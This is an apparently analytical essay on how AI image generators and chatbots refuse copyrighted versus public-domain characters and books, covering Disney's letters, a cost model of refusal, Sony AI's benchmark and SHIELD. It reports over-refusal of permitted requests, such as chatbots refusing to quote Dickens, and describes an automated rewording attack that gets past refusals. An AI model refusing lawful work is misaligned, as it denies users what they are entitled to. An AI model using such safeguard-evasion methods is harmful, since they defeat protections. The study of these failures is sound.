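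So the rule seems to have been based on permission. For most modern characters, permission and copyright status lead to the same result, but they differ when a character has no owner or its copyright has expired. A licence can also come with conditions. Anyone may put the 1928 Mickey in a horror film, but if Mickey were available only through a licence from Disney, its terms would probably forbid that.

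### Gemini before and after Disney's letter

Disney's cease-and-desist letter to Google became public on the day of the OpenAI deal, according to Android Authority (2025). In the 32-page letter, Disney called Google's service a "virtual vending machine" for Disney's property, according to TechRadar's *Disney just shut down AI image prompts for its characters*. Engadget's *Google pulls AI-generated videos of Disney characters from YouTube* reported that Google removed dozens of AI-generated videos from YouTube within days, including some with Mickey Mouse.

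Before Google blocked these prompts, the trade publication Deadline asked Gemini for Yoda, Iron Man, Elsa and Winnie-the-Pooh and got high-quality pictures of all four. In early 2026, Haughton tried another set of characters for the Disney fan site WDWNT, with only Elsa in common.

| Character | Status in the US in early 2026 | Deadline's test | WDWNT's test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elsa | Protected | Drawn | Blocked |
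| Moana, Darth Vader, Spider-Man | Protected | Not tried | Blocked |
| Yoda, Iron Man | Protected | Drawn | Not tried |
| Winnie-the-Pooh | Free in Milne's books, protected in Disney's films | Drawn | Not tried |
| Bambi | Free in Salten's novel, protected in Disney's film | Not tried | Blocked |
| Mickey and Minnie Mouse | Free in the cartoons of 1928 to 1930, protected in later designs | Not tried | Drawn in Disney's official style |
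| Donald Duck | Protected until the end of 2029 | Not tried | Drawn in Disney's official style |

Elsa's result is the easiest to interpret. Gemini drew her before the blocks and refused to afterwards, though she was under copyright and about equally famous throughout. TechRadar reported the same change for Yoda and Iron Man. Refusing to draw these characters is the right result under copyright law unless Google has a licence or a defence, but their legal status can't explain why Gemini began refusing when it did. Google's refusal message cited "concerns from third-party content providers", which refers to an owner's objection.

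Bambi is harder to score because he is only partly in the public domain. Haughton was testing Disney characters, so Gemini was probably right to refuse that request. But if Gemini refuses the name "Bambi" on its own, it also blocks someone illustrating Salten's book, in which Bambi is a European roe deer.

Gemini was right to accept the names Mickey and Minnie, but it drew the wrong versions. Haughton asked for them at Disney parks and got pictures in official Disney styles, so the output probably included expression added in later works. A system that accepts Mickey because his first cartoons are in the public domain should draw him as he looked in them. No version of Donald Duck is in the public domain yet, so drawing him was clearly an under-refusal.

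Haughton's test can't measure the gap between Gemini's refusals of protected and free material, because it contained no clear request for free material. Gemini refused four of the five fully protected characters that Haughton tried (80%) and one of the three split characters (33%). Counting the split characters as free would be a mistake, since Haughton wasn't asking for the free versions of Bambi, Mickey or Minnie. It would make the results look quite good, with a refusal gap of 47 points.

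Fame and a simple rule against Disney characters don't explain the pattern either, because Gemini drew Mickey, the most famous character in the test. Haughton noticed that Gemini seemed to block brands Disney had bought, such as Marvel and Star Wars, while allowing its classic characters. But that doesn't fit every result, since Elsa and Moana are Disney's own creations and Bambi is about as classic as Donald. Google's blocklist may have been incomplete, or Google may still have been adding names when Haughton ran the test. Android Authority reported that Google was blocking all Disney-related requests, which conflicts with Haughton's pictures unless Google later widened the blocks.

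These are small tests by journalists and fans, with no count of attempts, so they can show that Gemini once drew Donald Duck but not how often it would have done so.

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, said in February 2026 that it was rushing to block famous characters in its video generator Seedance 2.0 after Disney and Paramount sent letters, according to Ars Technica's *ByteDance backpedals after Seedance 2.0 turned Hollywood icons into AI “clip art”* (2026). OpenAI, Google and ByteDance all tightened their filters after large rights holders complained. Barkin points out that OpenAI told the large talent agencies about Sora's policy but may not have told smaller creators, which fits the complaints about the Gruffalo and the NEINhorn.

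### The company's calculation

A company doesn't have to misunderstand copyright to refuse Dracula. It may simply think that a mistaken yes would cost it much more than a mistaken no. Suppose that p is the chance that the output infringes, L is the company's expected loss if it does, and b is what the company gains by serving a lawful request. Refusing pays when

p × L > (1 − p) × b

which is the same as p > b ÷ (b + L). With an invented b of $0.05 and L of $1.50, the company should refuse whenever p is above 0.05 ÷ 1.55, or about 3%.

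L is small here because most infringing pictures never lead to a claim. US law, however, allows large awards when one does. An owner can ask for statutory damages, which don't require proof of financial harm. They range from $750 to $30,000 for each work infringed and can reach $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026). If one infringing picture in 20,000 led to an award, and the company had no other costs, the threshold would vary like this:

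| Award | L | Refusal starts at |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $750 | $0.04 | 57% |
| $30,000 | $1.50 | 3% |
| $150,000 | $7.50 | 0.7% |

Although the character is the same in every row, a company's refusals would depend heavily on its guess about damages. A company that expects the lowest award would serve requests that are more likely than not to be lawful, while one that fears the highest would refuse some requests that are 99% likely to be lawful.

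The formula is too simple because statutory damages are counted per work, so the thousandth picture of Elsa may add little to the award that the first one triggered. The calculation therefore makes more sense for a whole character than for a single request. This favours blocklists, because adding a name to a list is a decision about the whole character.

Total damages can still be large. At the maximum rate for wilful infringement, infringing one work for each of 200 characters would cost $30 million. Midjourney, an image generator that the studios have sued, had revenue of about $300 million in 2024, according to Brooklyn Law School's *When AI Draws Batman*. Stohr's *Cox Wins US Court Ruling Curbing Music Copyright Suits* reports that a jury in a music case against the internet provider Cox awarded $1 billion for more than 10,000 works, or almost $100,000 each. An appeals court later threw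 out that award.

Claims over AI output may be harder to bring in bulk than claims over copied files. Bloomberg Government's *Disney’s Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* explains that every output differs from the original, so copyright owners will probably have to argue similarity and fair use separately for each alleged infringement. That lowers L, especially for owners who can't afford to argue so many claims.

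L also includes losses outside court. Yves Bergquist, who runs a programme on AI in media at the University of Southern California, told TheWrap that "it is not worth pissing off studios" for companies such as Google and OpenAI, which want good relations with media businesses. OpenAI was negotiating with rights owners who might become partners or investors. A user whose Dracula request is refused has nothing comparable to offer, and nobody sends these companies a 32-page letter about Dracula.

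### Disney v. Midjourney and the 2026 Supreme Court ruling

How large L should be depends partly on questions that US courts haven't settled. Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025, and the court later combined their case with one from Warner Bros. The studios allege that Midjourney itself makes unlawful copies (direct infringement) and that it is responsible for copying by its users (secondary infringement). Midjourney's main defence is fair use. *Midjourney strikes back* (Grant, 2026) reports that the company has also sought evidence of the studios' own use of AI, arguing that this could show the industry considers such copying fair.

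On 25 March 2026, the day after OpenAI announced the end of Sora, the Supreme Court made part of the studios' case harder to prove. In *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*, music companies had sued Cox for continuing to provide internet service to subscribers whom they had repeatedly reported for illegal downloads. The Court held that contributory infringement, one form of secondary liability, requires intent. A copyright owner can prove intent only by showing that the company encouraged the infringement or offered a service tailored to it, not merely that it knew some customers infringed. All nine justices agreed that Cox should win, although two thought the majority had narrowed the law unnecessarily.

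Before the ruling, lower courts could hold a company liable if it knew about infringement and materially contributed to it, so a studio's letter increased the company's legal risk by giving it that knowledge. OpenAI and Google tightened their filters under that older rule. A letter alone now adds less risk, at least for contributory infringement.

Ignoring a letter of complaint can still be risky after *Cox*. The ruling doesn't protect a company that infringes directly, and an image generator is a much easier target for that claim than an internet provider, because Midjourney's system produces the picture, while Cox carried files that its subscribers had chosen. If a court treats Midjourney as the one making the copy, ignoring a letter could help show that the infringement was wilful. The ruling also left vicarious liability in place, which applies when a company profits directly from infringement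 that it has the right and ability to control.

In July 2026, Midjourney asked for judgment on the contributory claim, relying on *Cox*. The studios replied that the motion didn't address vicarious liability and that their complaints contained plenty of allegations of intent (MLex, *Warner, Disney oppose judgment in US copyright case against Midjourney*, 2026). The motion was still pending in mid-October (PayAuthors, *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image*, 2026). Meanwhile, a magistrate judge had approved an agreement requiring Midjourney to give the studios' lawyers a complete copy of the image and video data it used to train several of its models.

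MLex's *Minimax fails to beat US copyright infringement claims by movie studios* (2026) reports that in May 2026 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss the studios' direct and secondary claims against MiniMax, the company behind the video generator Hailuo AI. The studios had plausibly alleged that MiniMax produced "near perfect likenesses" of their characters, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026). The decision only lets the case continue. A month later, however, the New York Times dropped its contributory claim against OpenAI because of *Cox*, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *New York Times abandons contributory infringement claim v. OpenAI* (2026).

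Even a final judgment against Midjourney might do little to clarify the law on characters that are only partly in the public domain. Grant lists Superman, Scooby-Doo, Bugs Bunny, Bart Simpson, Yoda and Darth Vader among the studios' characters, and all of them are still under copyright. A ruling that Midjourney can't draw Yoda wouldn't settle how a company should handle a request for the 1928 version of Mickey Mouse.

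Testers can use *Cox* to check the cost explanation. If the ruling reduced L from $1.50 to $0.50, the refusal threshold would rise from 3% to about 9%. A company following the calculation should therefore have become more willing to draw doubtful characters after March 2026. A company following legal status should not have changed its answers, because the ruling put no character in the public domain.

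### Why refusal can pay without being accurate

The calculation is a reasonable explanation of over-refusal, but it doesn't make the refusals correct. Suppose one in 20 of Sora's Dracula videos would have copied Universal's film. That 5% risk is above the 3% threshold, so refusing all 20 requests saves the company money. But 19 of those refusals are wrong about copyright, because they turn away people who would have received a lawful video.

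The threshold also depends on b. Five cents is roughly what a lawful picture might be worth to the company, but it could be worth far more to the person asking for it. If b were $1, refusal would start at 40%. The company has no reason to use the higher figure unless users leave over refusals, so its threshold will tend to be lower than is best for the public.

The calculation explains why Sora refused to generate Dracula better than it explains Gemini's behaviour. Donald Duck is fully protected, Disney had just sent Google a long letter, and a recognisable picture of him carries an obvious risk. A company carefully weighing p against L would have blocked him before Bambi. Gemini drew him, so some of its errors probably came from an incomplete filter.

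The company could also reduce the risk without refusing, by steering the generator towards Stoker's description and checking the result against the 1931 film. Suppose this cost one cent per request and reduced the chance of infringement from 5% to 1%. The company would then gain more than two cents on average from serving a Dracula request, instead of losing almost three, and the user would get a lawful Dracula.

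## Sony AI's test of fourteen image generators

The journalists and fans who tested Sora 2 and Gemini tried only a few prompts each, too few to estimate a refusal rate. Sony AI's benchmark is large enough to do so. In March 2026, Hoag and colleagues sent the same 1,809 prompts to fourteen image generators, and three refused almost every character and celebrity named in the prompts. This is good evidence that names trigger refusals, but much weaker evidence about copyright, because the benchmark has no comparison group of characters that anyone may use.

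### Nine prompts for each name

The benchmark covers 116 fictional characters, 46 celebrities and 39 company logos, with nine prompts for each. Three of the nine prompts name the subject, for example "A depiction of Wonder Woman (comic superhero/villain - DC Comics)", and two of those three also describe the subject's appearance. The other six describe the subject without naming it, in about 30 words, in about 60 words or as a list of keywords.

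Besides the refusal rate, Hoag and colleagues measured an occurrence rate, the share of all prompts that produced a picture in which an automatic detector recognised a character, celebrity or logo. Refused prompts count towards the total, so refusing more tends to lower the occurrence rate.

| Model | Refusal rate | Occurrence rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon Titan Image G2 | 50% | 17% |
| Amazon Nova Canvas | 37% | 14% |
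| Runway Gen-4 Image | 31% | 19% |
| OpenAI GPT Image 1 | 16% | 40% |
| OpenAI DALL·E 3 | 11% | 18% |
| Google Nano Banana | 11% | 45% |
| Google Imagen 3 | 6% | 44% |
| Google Imagen 4 | 5% | 49% |
| Three commercial models from Stability AI | 1% each | 38–42% |
| Three open-weight models | 0% | 34–44% |

The open-weight models give a rough idea of what happens without a filter. Google's two Imagen models refused about one prompt in twenty and produced recognisable output at least as often as the open-weight models. DALL·E 3 refused as many prompts as Nano Banana, but its occurrence rate was less than half of Nano Banana's. Prompt rewriting may explain the difference, since a rewritten prompt doesn't count as a refusal.

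### Why the refusals look like name matching

Titan Image G2, Nova Canvas and Gen-4 Image each refused about 80% of the prompts that contained a name. They refused only 1–2% of all logo prompts, but nearly 100% of the named prompts in the other four categories (celebrities, superheroes, cartoon characters and video game characters). Logos make up 39 of the 201 entries, so refusing every named prompt except those for logos would give a rate of 81%.

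Refusals fell sharply when prompts left out the name. Hoag and colleagues report that named prompts were refused two to five times as often as descriptions. That range fits the two Amazon models, but the category figures in the paper's appendix imply a ratio of about ten for Gen-4 Image, which refused only around 7% of the 60-word descriptions.

Titan Image G2 refused 42% of prompts that gave only a 60-word description, and about 80% of those that put the name before the same kind of description. Adding a description to a bare name hardly changed the refusal rate.

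The descriptions, written by a small language model, Llama 3.1-8B, were not very good. One gives Wonder Woman "long, flowing golden hair", although her hair is black. The image generators may have accepted some descriptions because they described somebody else. But they still refused prompts that combined such descriptions with the character's name, so the name seems to have mattered more than the details.

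Names can't explain every refusal. Titan Image G2 refused 66% of the 60-word superhero descriptions, though none included a name. Its overall refusal rate rose from 29% to 42% as the descriptions grew from 30 to 60 words. Some part of the system must have analysed the description or checked the finished picture.

The pattern doesn't match copyright law either. The three strictest models refused to draw named celebrities, whose faces copyright doesn't cover, though a company may have good privacy reasons to refuse them. The same models drew logos, some of which are under copyright. This also makes it less likely that the filters block anything owned by a large company, since logos directly represent companies. An incomplete filter seems a more likely explanation than legal reasoning, especially since other companies' filters had different gaps. DALL·E 3 refused logos more often than anything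 else (24%), while the Imagen models refused a substantial share of requests only for superheroes.

### Fame made little difference

On average, the models refused the more popular entries only 1.2 times as often as the less popular ones. If the filters reacted mainly to fame, the gap should have been much larger, for example between Donkey Kong and Akira Yuki, the *Virtua Fighter* character. Hoag and colleagues expected such a gap because a company writing a blocklist would presumably start with the best-known names.

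That is evidence against the simplest fame proxy, a short list of the most famous characters. It doesn't rule out a longer list, because even the "less mainstream" entries were probably not very obscure. The three strictest models also refused nearly every named character, so a preference for blocking famous ones would have been hard to detect in their results.

Another problem is that the named prompts included each entry's category and its origin, such as a franchise or company. A filter with no entry for Akira Yuki could still have reacted to the words "video game character" or to the name of his series. Hoag and colleagues acknowledge that this extra information may have raised the refusal rates. It may also have hidden an effect of fame, if prompts for obscure characters named a famous franchise.

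A company's name alone can trigger a refusal. In late 2023, 404 Media found that Microsoft's Bing Image Creator was rejecting the one-word prompt "Disney". Minutes later, Bing accepted the same prompt and drew Donald Duck, among others. To separate the effect of the company's name from that of the character's name, Hoag and colleagues would have had to send some prompts with the character's name alone.

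### No free characters to compare

The benchmark includes no public-domain characters, so nobody can calculate a refusal gap from these results. Adding twenty such characters, at nine prompts each, would have filled the missing column of the four-cell test and made the benchmark only a tenth larger.

The list includes Mickey Mouse as a single entry. No prompt template specifies his 1928 version, and the results don't separate pictures of that version from pictures of the modern one.

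Hoag and colleagues did not set out to measure over-refusal, and they state that their results do not assess legal risk. Their employer also has more reason to worry about the opposite error, where a generator produces a protected character. An earlier Sony AI study, *How to Evaluate and Mitigate IP Infringement in Visual Generative AI?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), names Sony among the companies whose characters image generators reproduce. This may help explain why the benchmark has no free characters, though it doesn't make the numbers less reliable.

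Other researchers also assign copyright by character name. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a benchmark for image filters that must adapt to different policies, lists Mickey Mouse among "recognizable copyrighted fictional characters" without specifying a version. *InGuard* (2026), which describes a guardrail from Alibaba, goes further by including Snow White among its benchmark's five "controlled" characters, although anyone may use the Brothers Grimm's version.

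In that benchmark, a prompt that names Snow White counts as a risk, while a prompt for Luffy, the hero of the manga *One Piece*, counts as harmless. A description of a lookalike, such as a round blue robot that resembles the Japanese cartoon cat Doraemon, also counts as harmless. The paper presents these labels as policy, not law, and Alibaba may set its own policy for its products. But a filter that scored perfectly on this benchmark would refuse prompts that name Snow White, although the name is free to use, and allow prompts for Luffy, who is under copyright.

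### What an F1 score of 71% means

The occurrence rates depend on Sony AI's detector, a vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures. Hoag and colleagues instructed it to give only the character's name, without the publisher. In one of their examples, "Disney Mickey Mouse" becomes "Mickey Mouse". The detector would therefore give the same answer for a faithful drawing of the 1928 Mickey and a copy of the modern one.

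The detector also made many mistakes at the simpler task of deciding whether a picture showed any character, celebrity or logo. On 14,809 labelled pictures, it was right 67.7% of the time and had an F1 score of 71.3%. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged pictures that were flagged correctly, with recall, the share of pictures that should have been flagged and were.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

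The F1 score is high only when precision and recall are both high. The detector's 71% is eight percentage points above what it would have scored by flagging every picture. It should have flagged 6,885 of the labelled pictures, or 46%, so flagging them all would have given a recall of 100%, a precision of 46% and an F1 score of 63%.

The detector's recall was about 86% and its precision about 61%, calculated from the published figures. It flagged 48% of the pictures labelled as not showing the intended character. Some of these may not have been real mistakes, because a flagged picture of a different character would count as a false alarm. False alarms were probably rarer in the main test, where the detector recognised someone in only about 8% of cases when the prompt described a celebrity without naming them.

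The occurrence rates are therefore rough. The evidence for name matching doesn't depend on the detector, because it comes from the refusal rates, which are based on the services' error codes.

Those codes don't show why a model refused. Nano Banana refused 34% of the 60-word descriptions of celebrities but only 4% of the keyword lists about the same people, which is hard to explain as protection of intellectual property. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a test of stereotypes in generated pictures, reports that Nano Banana's successor, Nano Banana 2, returned no image for 21.2% of requests, including neutral ones about Persian people or life in Bangladesh. Some of the refusals Sony AI counted may therefore have come from caution about depicting people in general. OpenAI's newer GPT Image 2 failed to return an image for only 0.3% of the same requests, so results for one generation of models may not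 apply to the next.

### Characters that appear without their names

He and colleagues had already shown in 2024 that a generator can draw a character without being given its name. They tested 50 popular characters on several models. The open-weight generator Playground v2.5 produced about 60% of them from the name alone and about 48% from a 60-word description that left out the name. The prompt "videogame, plumber" consistently produced Nintendo's Mario.

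To find such prompts, He and colleagues had a language model suggest 50 words for each character, then ranked the words by how often they appeared with the character's name in LAION-2B, a huge collection of captioned pictures from the web. The five highest-ranked words produced almost as many characters as the 60-word descriptions did, probably because image generators learn from captions like these, so a few ordinary words can become tied to one character's appearance. DALL·E 3 blocked the names at the time but still drew characters from descriptions.

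At least nine of the 50 "copyrighted" characters come from sources that are now in the public domain in the United States: Mickey Mouse, Winnie-the-Pooh, Piglet, Peter Pan, Tinker Bell, Snow White, Cinderella, Rapunzel and Puss in Boots. The scoring by He and colleagues doesn't distinguish the public-domain version of any of these characters from the protected one.

### When a free request yields the protected version

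The same associations cause trouble for someone who wants a public-domain character. Suppose a user asks for a girl with snow-white skin, red lips and black hair who lives with seven dwarfs, all details from the Grimms' tale. Many captions containing those words presumably belong to pictures from Disney's 1937 film, so the generator may well add Disney's yellow skirt and puffed sleeves. Asking for "Snow White" by name would probably make this more likely.

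In *Copyright and AI Training*, the law professor Matthew Sag uses the term "Snoopy problem" for a closely related tendency of generative models to memorise and reproduce distinctive protected characters. A character appears in many poses and scenes, so a model can learn its general appearance without memorising any one picture. Deleting duplicate pictures from the training data therefore doesn't help much. For a split character, the appearance a model learns is probably close to the later, better-known design.

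Training only on licensed pictures doesn't solve this either. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports that CommonCanvas-XL-C, a generator trained only on Creative Commons photographs, still drew recognisable versions of Mickey Mouse, Spider-Man, Darth Vader and Iron Man. The paper also includes a training picture for each character, presumably a photograph of a toy or costume, and a photographer's licence for such a picture doesn't cover the character.

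As with Dorothy, this drift can turn a lawful request into an infringing picture. Shortly before the 1928 cartoons entered the public domain, Disney said it would continue to protect its rights in "the more modern versions of Mickey Mouse" (Fortune, 2024).

None of these studies measured how often generators draw the copyrighted version of a partly public-domain character, because that would require a detector that can tell the versions apart. In one example, Gemini drew Mickey in Disney's official style for Haughton, although the prompts mentioned Disney's parks. In *Mickey-1928*, the description of a generator trained further on 96 stills from the 1928 cartoons, Pclanglais warns that users should still check whether each picture shows the public-domain design.

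A company could try to prevent drift with a negative prompt, a list of things for the generator to avoid. For the 1928 Mickey, the list might include a pear-shaped body. A study by He and colleagues tested negative prompts for a different purpose, stopping a character from appearing at all, and its results suggest that preventing drift this way would be difficult.

| What He and colleagues changed | Characters detected, out of 50 |
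| --- | --- |
| Nothing (the prompt is the character's name) | 30 |
| Negative prompt with "copyrighted character" and ten typical keywords | 23 |
| Prompt rewriting alone | 14 |
| Rewriting, and a negative prompt with the name and ten keywords | 4 |

When the prompt still named the character, listing features to avoid removed only seven of the 30 characters. Some of the other 23 may have lost a typical feature but stayed recognisable, which would be enough for a user who only wants the later additions gone. The study by He and colleagues didn't test whether this happened.

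The study's best method steers away from the character, so it would completely fail a user who is entitled to the 1928 Mickey. The result would still look like a success, because the study measures whether users get what they want by checking for general traits, and for Mickey the trait is "cartoon mouse". Any cartoon mouse would pass, which is a fair substitute when Mickey is off limits but not when the user is entitled to the 1928 version.

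### Vision models that flag lookalikes

A company might instead let the generator draw and have a second model reject any picture that shows the protected version. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Vision-Language Models Detect Images Copyright Infringement from GenAI?*, tested seven vision models on a simpler version of that job. They collected 200 pictures for each of five characters: Iron Man, Batman, Spider-Man, Superman and Mario. People labeled each picture as showing either the character or a lookalike that shared a few features with him.

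The vision models rarely missed a picture of the character they were checking for, but they also flagged many lookalikes. Without examples, GPT-4o identified every Batman, but its precision, the share of flagged pictures that actually showed him, was only 37%. Claude 3.5 identified every Spider-Man with a precision of 42%. Labelled examples usually helped. The highest precision for any character was 82%, which GPT-4o mini reached on Mario.

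When Xu and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini to justify some of its false alarms, it cited single features such as Batman's cape and mask or Mario's hat and moustache. They asked for "a plausible reason", which invites an explanation made up afterwards, so this is weak evidence about what caused the mistakes. The high number of false alarms is better established. Hoag and colleagues saw the same tendency in the newer Qwen3-VL models, although they tested only models with public weights.

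Naming the character in the question can make such a check less accurate. He et al. compared GPT-4V's answers with their own judgements of 200 pictures. GPT-4V agreed with them 82.5% of the time when asked about copyrighted characters in general, but only 69% when asked about a specific character by name.

None of Xu and colleagues' five characters has a public-domain version yet, so their test can't show how the generators would handle the 1928 Mickey. He would probably be harder to tell apart from the protected character than their lookalikes are, because he shares the modern Mickey's ears, face, tail and name, while a Batman lookalike shares a cape with Batman.

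Drift and false alarms make each other worse. Suppose 100 users ask for the 1928 Mickey and the generator draws the modern one for 60 of them (an invented figure). Suppose also, generously, that the final check tells the two versions apart as well as Sony AI's detector told pictures it should flag from the rest. The check would block about 52 of the 60 modern Mickeys and 19 of the 40 early ones. About 21 users would get the picture they asked for, 8 would get the protected modern one, and 71 would get a refusal.

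All 71 refusals would be over-refusals, because every user made a lawful request. In 52 of them, though, the check would have correctly blocked a protected picture that the generator should not have drawn. Making the check more lenient would let more protected pictures through, so the company would have to improve the generator first. Sora 2 could have refused Dracula in this way, by drawing Bela Lugosi's version and then blocking the video, but its message doesn't show whether it had drawn anything.

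## Public-domain books that chatbots refused to quote

None of the large image tests compared protected characters with free ones. By 2024, researchers testing chatbots were making that comparison with books, which suit it better. In a given country on a given date, the whole text of a novel is usually either protected or free, so a tester doesn't have to work out when a character first wore gloves or whether its red shoes are original enough to protect. Software can also check a quotation against the book word by word. Both groups include many famous titles, such as *A Tale of Two Cities* (free) and *To Kill a Mockingbird* (protected).

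A new translation or introduction has its own copyright even when the original book is in the public domain. Public-domain classics appear all over the web, so a model has probably memorised more of them than of modern novels. A chatbot that fails to quote a modern novel may not have memorised it, so a tester has to count refusals as well as copied words.

### The SHIELD tests

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *SHIELD*, collected 370 texts in five groups.

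| Group | Texts | Copyright status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best-selling books | 100 | Free in most countries |
| Best-selling books | 50 | Protected in most countries |
| Best-selling books | 20 | Free in some countries, protected in others |
| Lyrics of the most-streamed songs on Spotify | 100 | Protected |
| Famous English poems | 100 | Free |

Eight models received two types of prompt. A direct request named the work and its author and asked for the first 100 words of a book or a whole poem or song. A prefix prompt contained only the first 50 words of the text, which the model could continue without being told the title.

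Software counted refusals by searching the answers for stock phrases such as "I apologize", "I cannot provide" and "Here is a summary of". This method is easy to run, but it misses answers that change the subject, and it could count a continuation in which a character in the novel apologises. *Bridging the Copyright Gap* (2025), a later test of models that process images as well as text, used a language model to judge whether each answer was a direct or indirect refusal. That should catch changes of subject, but the count then depends on the judging model's accuracy.

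In the study's best example, a user asked Claude 3 for the first 1,000 words of *A Tale of Two Cities*. Claude apologised, said this "would be a direct copy of copyrighted material" and offered a summary. Dickens published the novel in 1859 and died in 1870, so it is in the public domain everywhere.

### Refusal gaps from 47 points to minus 17

Averaging the two prompt types gives these refusal rates for books:

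| Model | Protected books | Free books | Refusal gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 2% | 47 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10% | 3.5% | 6.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5% | 4% | 1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4% | 3.5% | 0.5 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 75% | 75% | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 1% | 1% | 0 |
| Gemini Pro | 3% | 3.5% | −0.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0% | 17% | −17 |

GPT-4o's 47 points are the average of two different results. When the prompt named the book, GPT-4o refused 98% of requests for copyrighted books. It refused four of the 200 prompts for public-domain books, so at most 4% of the direct requests, which makes the gap on direct requests at least 94 points. When the prompt was just the opening of a copyrighted book, it never refused, and the gap vanished. Its continuations usually departed from the original text after a few words, but one copied 119 words in a row. Sony AI's image generators similarly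 refused names far more often than descriptions.

Claude 3 Haiku refused every direct request, whether the book was free or protected, and half of the prefix prompts in each group, although it had memorised at least some of the free text. Liu and colleagues also used an automated attack, in which another language model keeps rewording a request until the target produces more of the book. For free books, the attack cut Claude's refusals from 100% to 15% and raised the average length of its longest copied passage from about 3 words to 39. So a user could get Claude to quote free classics, but only with a method designed to defeat safeguards. The same attack cut its refusals for protected books to 22%.

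Gemini 1.5 Pro had the strangest result, because it refused to quote public-domain books but never refused copyrighted ones. Liu and colleagues concluded that it couldn't tell them apart, but then it would normally have refused both at similar rates. More likely, they counted responses blocked by a provider's filter as refusals. Google's developer service stops an answer with the code RECITATION when the answer too closely resembles the model's training text. In 2024 a developer, Martin_Phee, reported in *RECITATION just started out the blue* that this had begun happening with documents freely available on the US Food and Drug Administration's website. Such a filter would stop public-domain classics most often, because those are the books a model can recite. Gemini 1.5 Pro also refused poems more often than song lyrics (14.5% against 2.5%), which is consistent with this explanation. However,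 the study doesn't report which refusals came from a filter.

GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 95% of direct requests for copyrighted song lyrics but only 18% of those for copyrighted books, so it seems to have learned to refuse lyrics in particular. It refused only 3.5% of the prompts for public-domain poems, so it wasn't refusing verse in general.

### Twenty books with a different status abroad

Liu and colleagues left readers to decide how a model should treat the 20 books whose copyright status varies by country. Max Beerbohm's *Zuleika Dobson* (1911) is in the public domain in the United States but under copyright in Britain until the end of 2026. *Gone with the Wind* (1936) has been in the public domain in Britain since 2020 but is under copyright in the United States until the end of 2031.

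Claude 3 Haiku refused all 20 direct requests, GPT-4o refused 16 and GPT-3.5 Turbo refused one. The paper interprets the increase from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o as greater awareness of copyright. But eight of the 20 books were published before 1929 and were already in the public domain in the United States in 2024, so refusing to quote them to an American user was a mistake. GPT-4o must have refused at least four of these eight, since there were only twelve other books.

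GPT-4o may have followed a cautious rule, such as refusing any book still protected in a major market. Its refusals may also have depended on the books' age. The books in the free group all date from 1920 or earlier and those in the protected group from 1934 or later, so any cutoff year in between would sort all 150 correctly. Age is a much better proxy for copyright status than fame, but a fixed cutoff goes out of date every January. *A Farewell to Arms* and *The Sound and the Fury* entered the public domain in the United States in 2025, and *As I Lay Dying* and *The Maltese Falcon* did in 2026. All four are in the mixed group, so anyone repeating the test would have to relabel them.

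Liu and colleagues suggest using the customer's location, as Netflix does to decide which films to offer. Some of the data for this exists. *Institutional Books* (2026), which describes a collection of digitised library books, uses labels from the HathiTrust library that separate "public domain" from "public domain in the United States". A chatbot can quote a book with the second label to a reader in Chicago, but the book may still be under copyright in Berlin.

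### How specifically GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 protected books

In *LLMs and Memorization*, Mueller, Görge and colleagues (2024) asked seven chatbots for as much text as possible, such as a full first chapter, from 20 copyrighted and 20 public-domain books. They sorted the books by the European rule that copyright ends 70 years after the author's death. They labelled at least 260 answers per model in each group by hand, which avoids the problems of relying on stock phrases.

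| Model | Protected books refused | Free books refused | Refusal gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 73.6% | 19.0% | 54.6 |
| Llama 2 70B | 44.1% | 11.5% | 32.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 96.0% | 91.1% | 4.9 |
| Luminous | 35.7% | 32.8% | 2.9 |
| OpenGPT-X | 4.4% | 4.5% | −0.1 |

The other two models, Alpaca and Vicuna, never refused.

GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 91% of these requests for public-domain books but only 3.5% of Liu and colleagues' prompts. The two studies may have used different versions of the model, but the length of the request probably matters too, since a chapter is much longer than 100 words. In Mueller and colleagues' sample, 56% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers about public-domain books were refusals that didn't cite copyright as the reason. In some of these, the model may have been refusing to produce any long quotation, regardless of copyright.

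Mueller and colleagues' own measure of how specifically a model protects copyrighted books is the copyright discrimination ratio. They counted the characters in copied passages longer than 160 characters, a limit borrowed from a German law on online platforms, and averaged them per book:

copyright discrimination ratio = copied characters per protected book ÷ copied characters per free book

A low ratio means that a model copies much less from protected books than from free ones. GPT-4 copied 775 characters per protected book and 33,034 per free one, while GPT-3.5 Turbo copied 62 and 2,716. Both ratios are 0.023, although GPT-4 copied twelve times as much from the free books. Alpaca scored slightly better (0.022) without refusing anything, mostly because it invented text instead of quoting. The ratio is useful for comparing how much protected text models leak, but it can't replace the refusal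 gap.

The same measurements on older versions show that a company can reach the same ratio in different ways. Between June and November 2023, GPT-3.5 Turbo's copying fell by about 98% for protected books and about 90% for public-domain books. Over the same period, GPT-4's copying from protected books fell by 77%, while its copying from public-domain books rose by 42%. OpenAI therefore reduced GPT-4's copying from protected books without making the model less useful for public-domain ones.

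A lack of information can't explain all of GPT-4's mistakes. It sometimes gave the correct publication date of a public-domain book and then claimed the book was under copyright. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite made a similar mistake in the Mickey Mouse poll.

### Song lyrics in four languages

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond English*, asked seven models for popular songs in English, French, Korean and Chinese, and wrote each request in all four languages. All the songs are under copyright, so the test can't give a refusal gap. But it holds legal status fixed and changes something irrelevant to it. These are GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusal rates:

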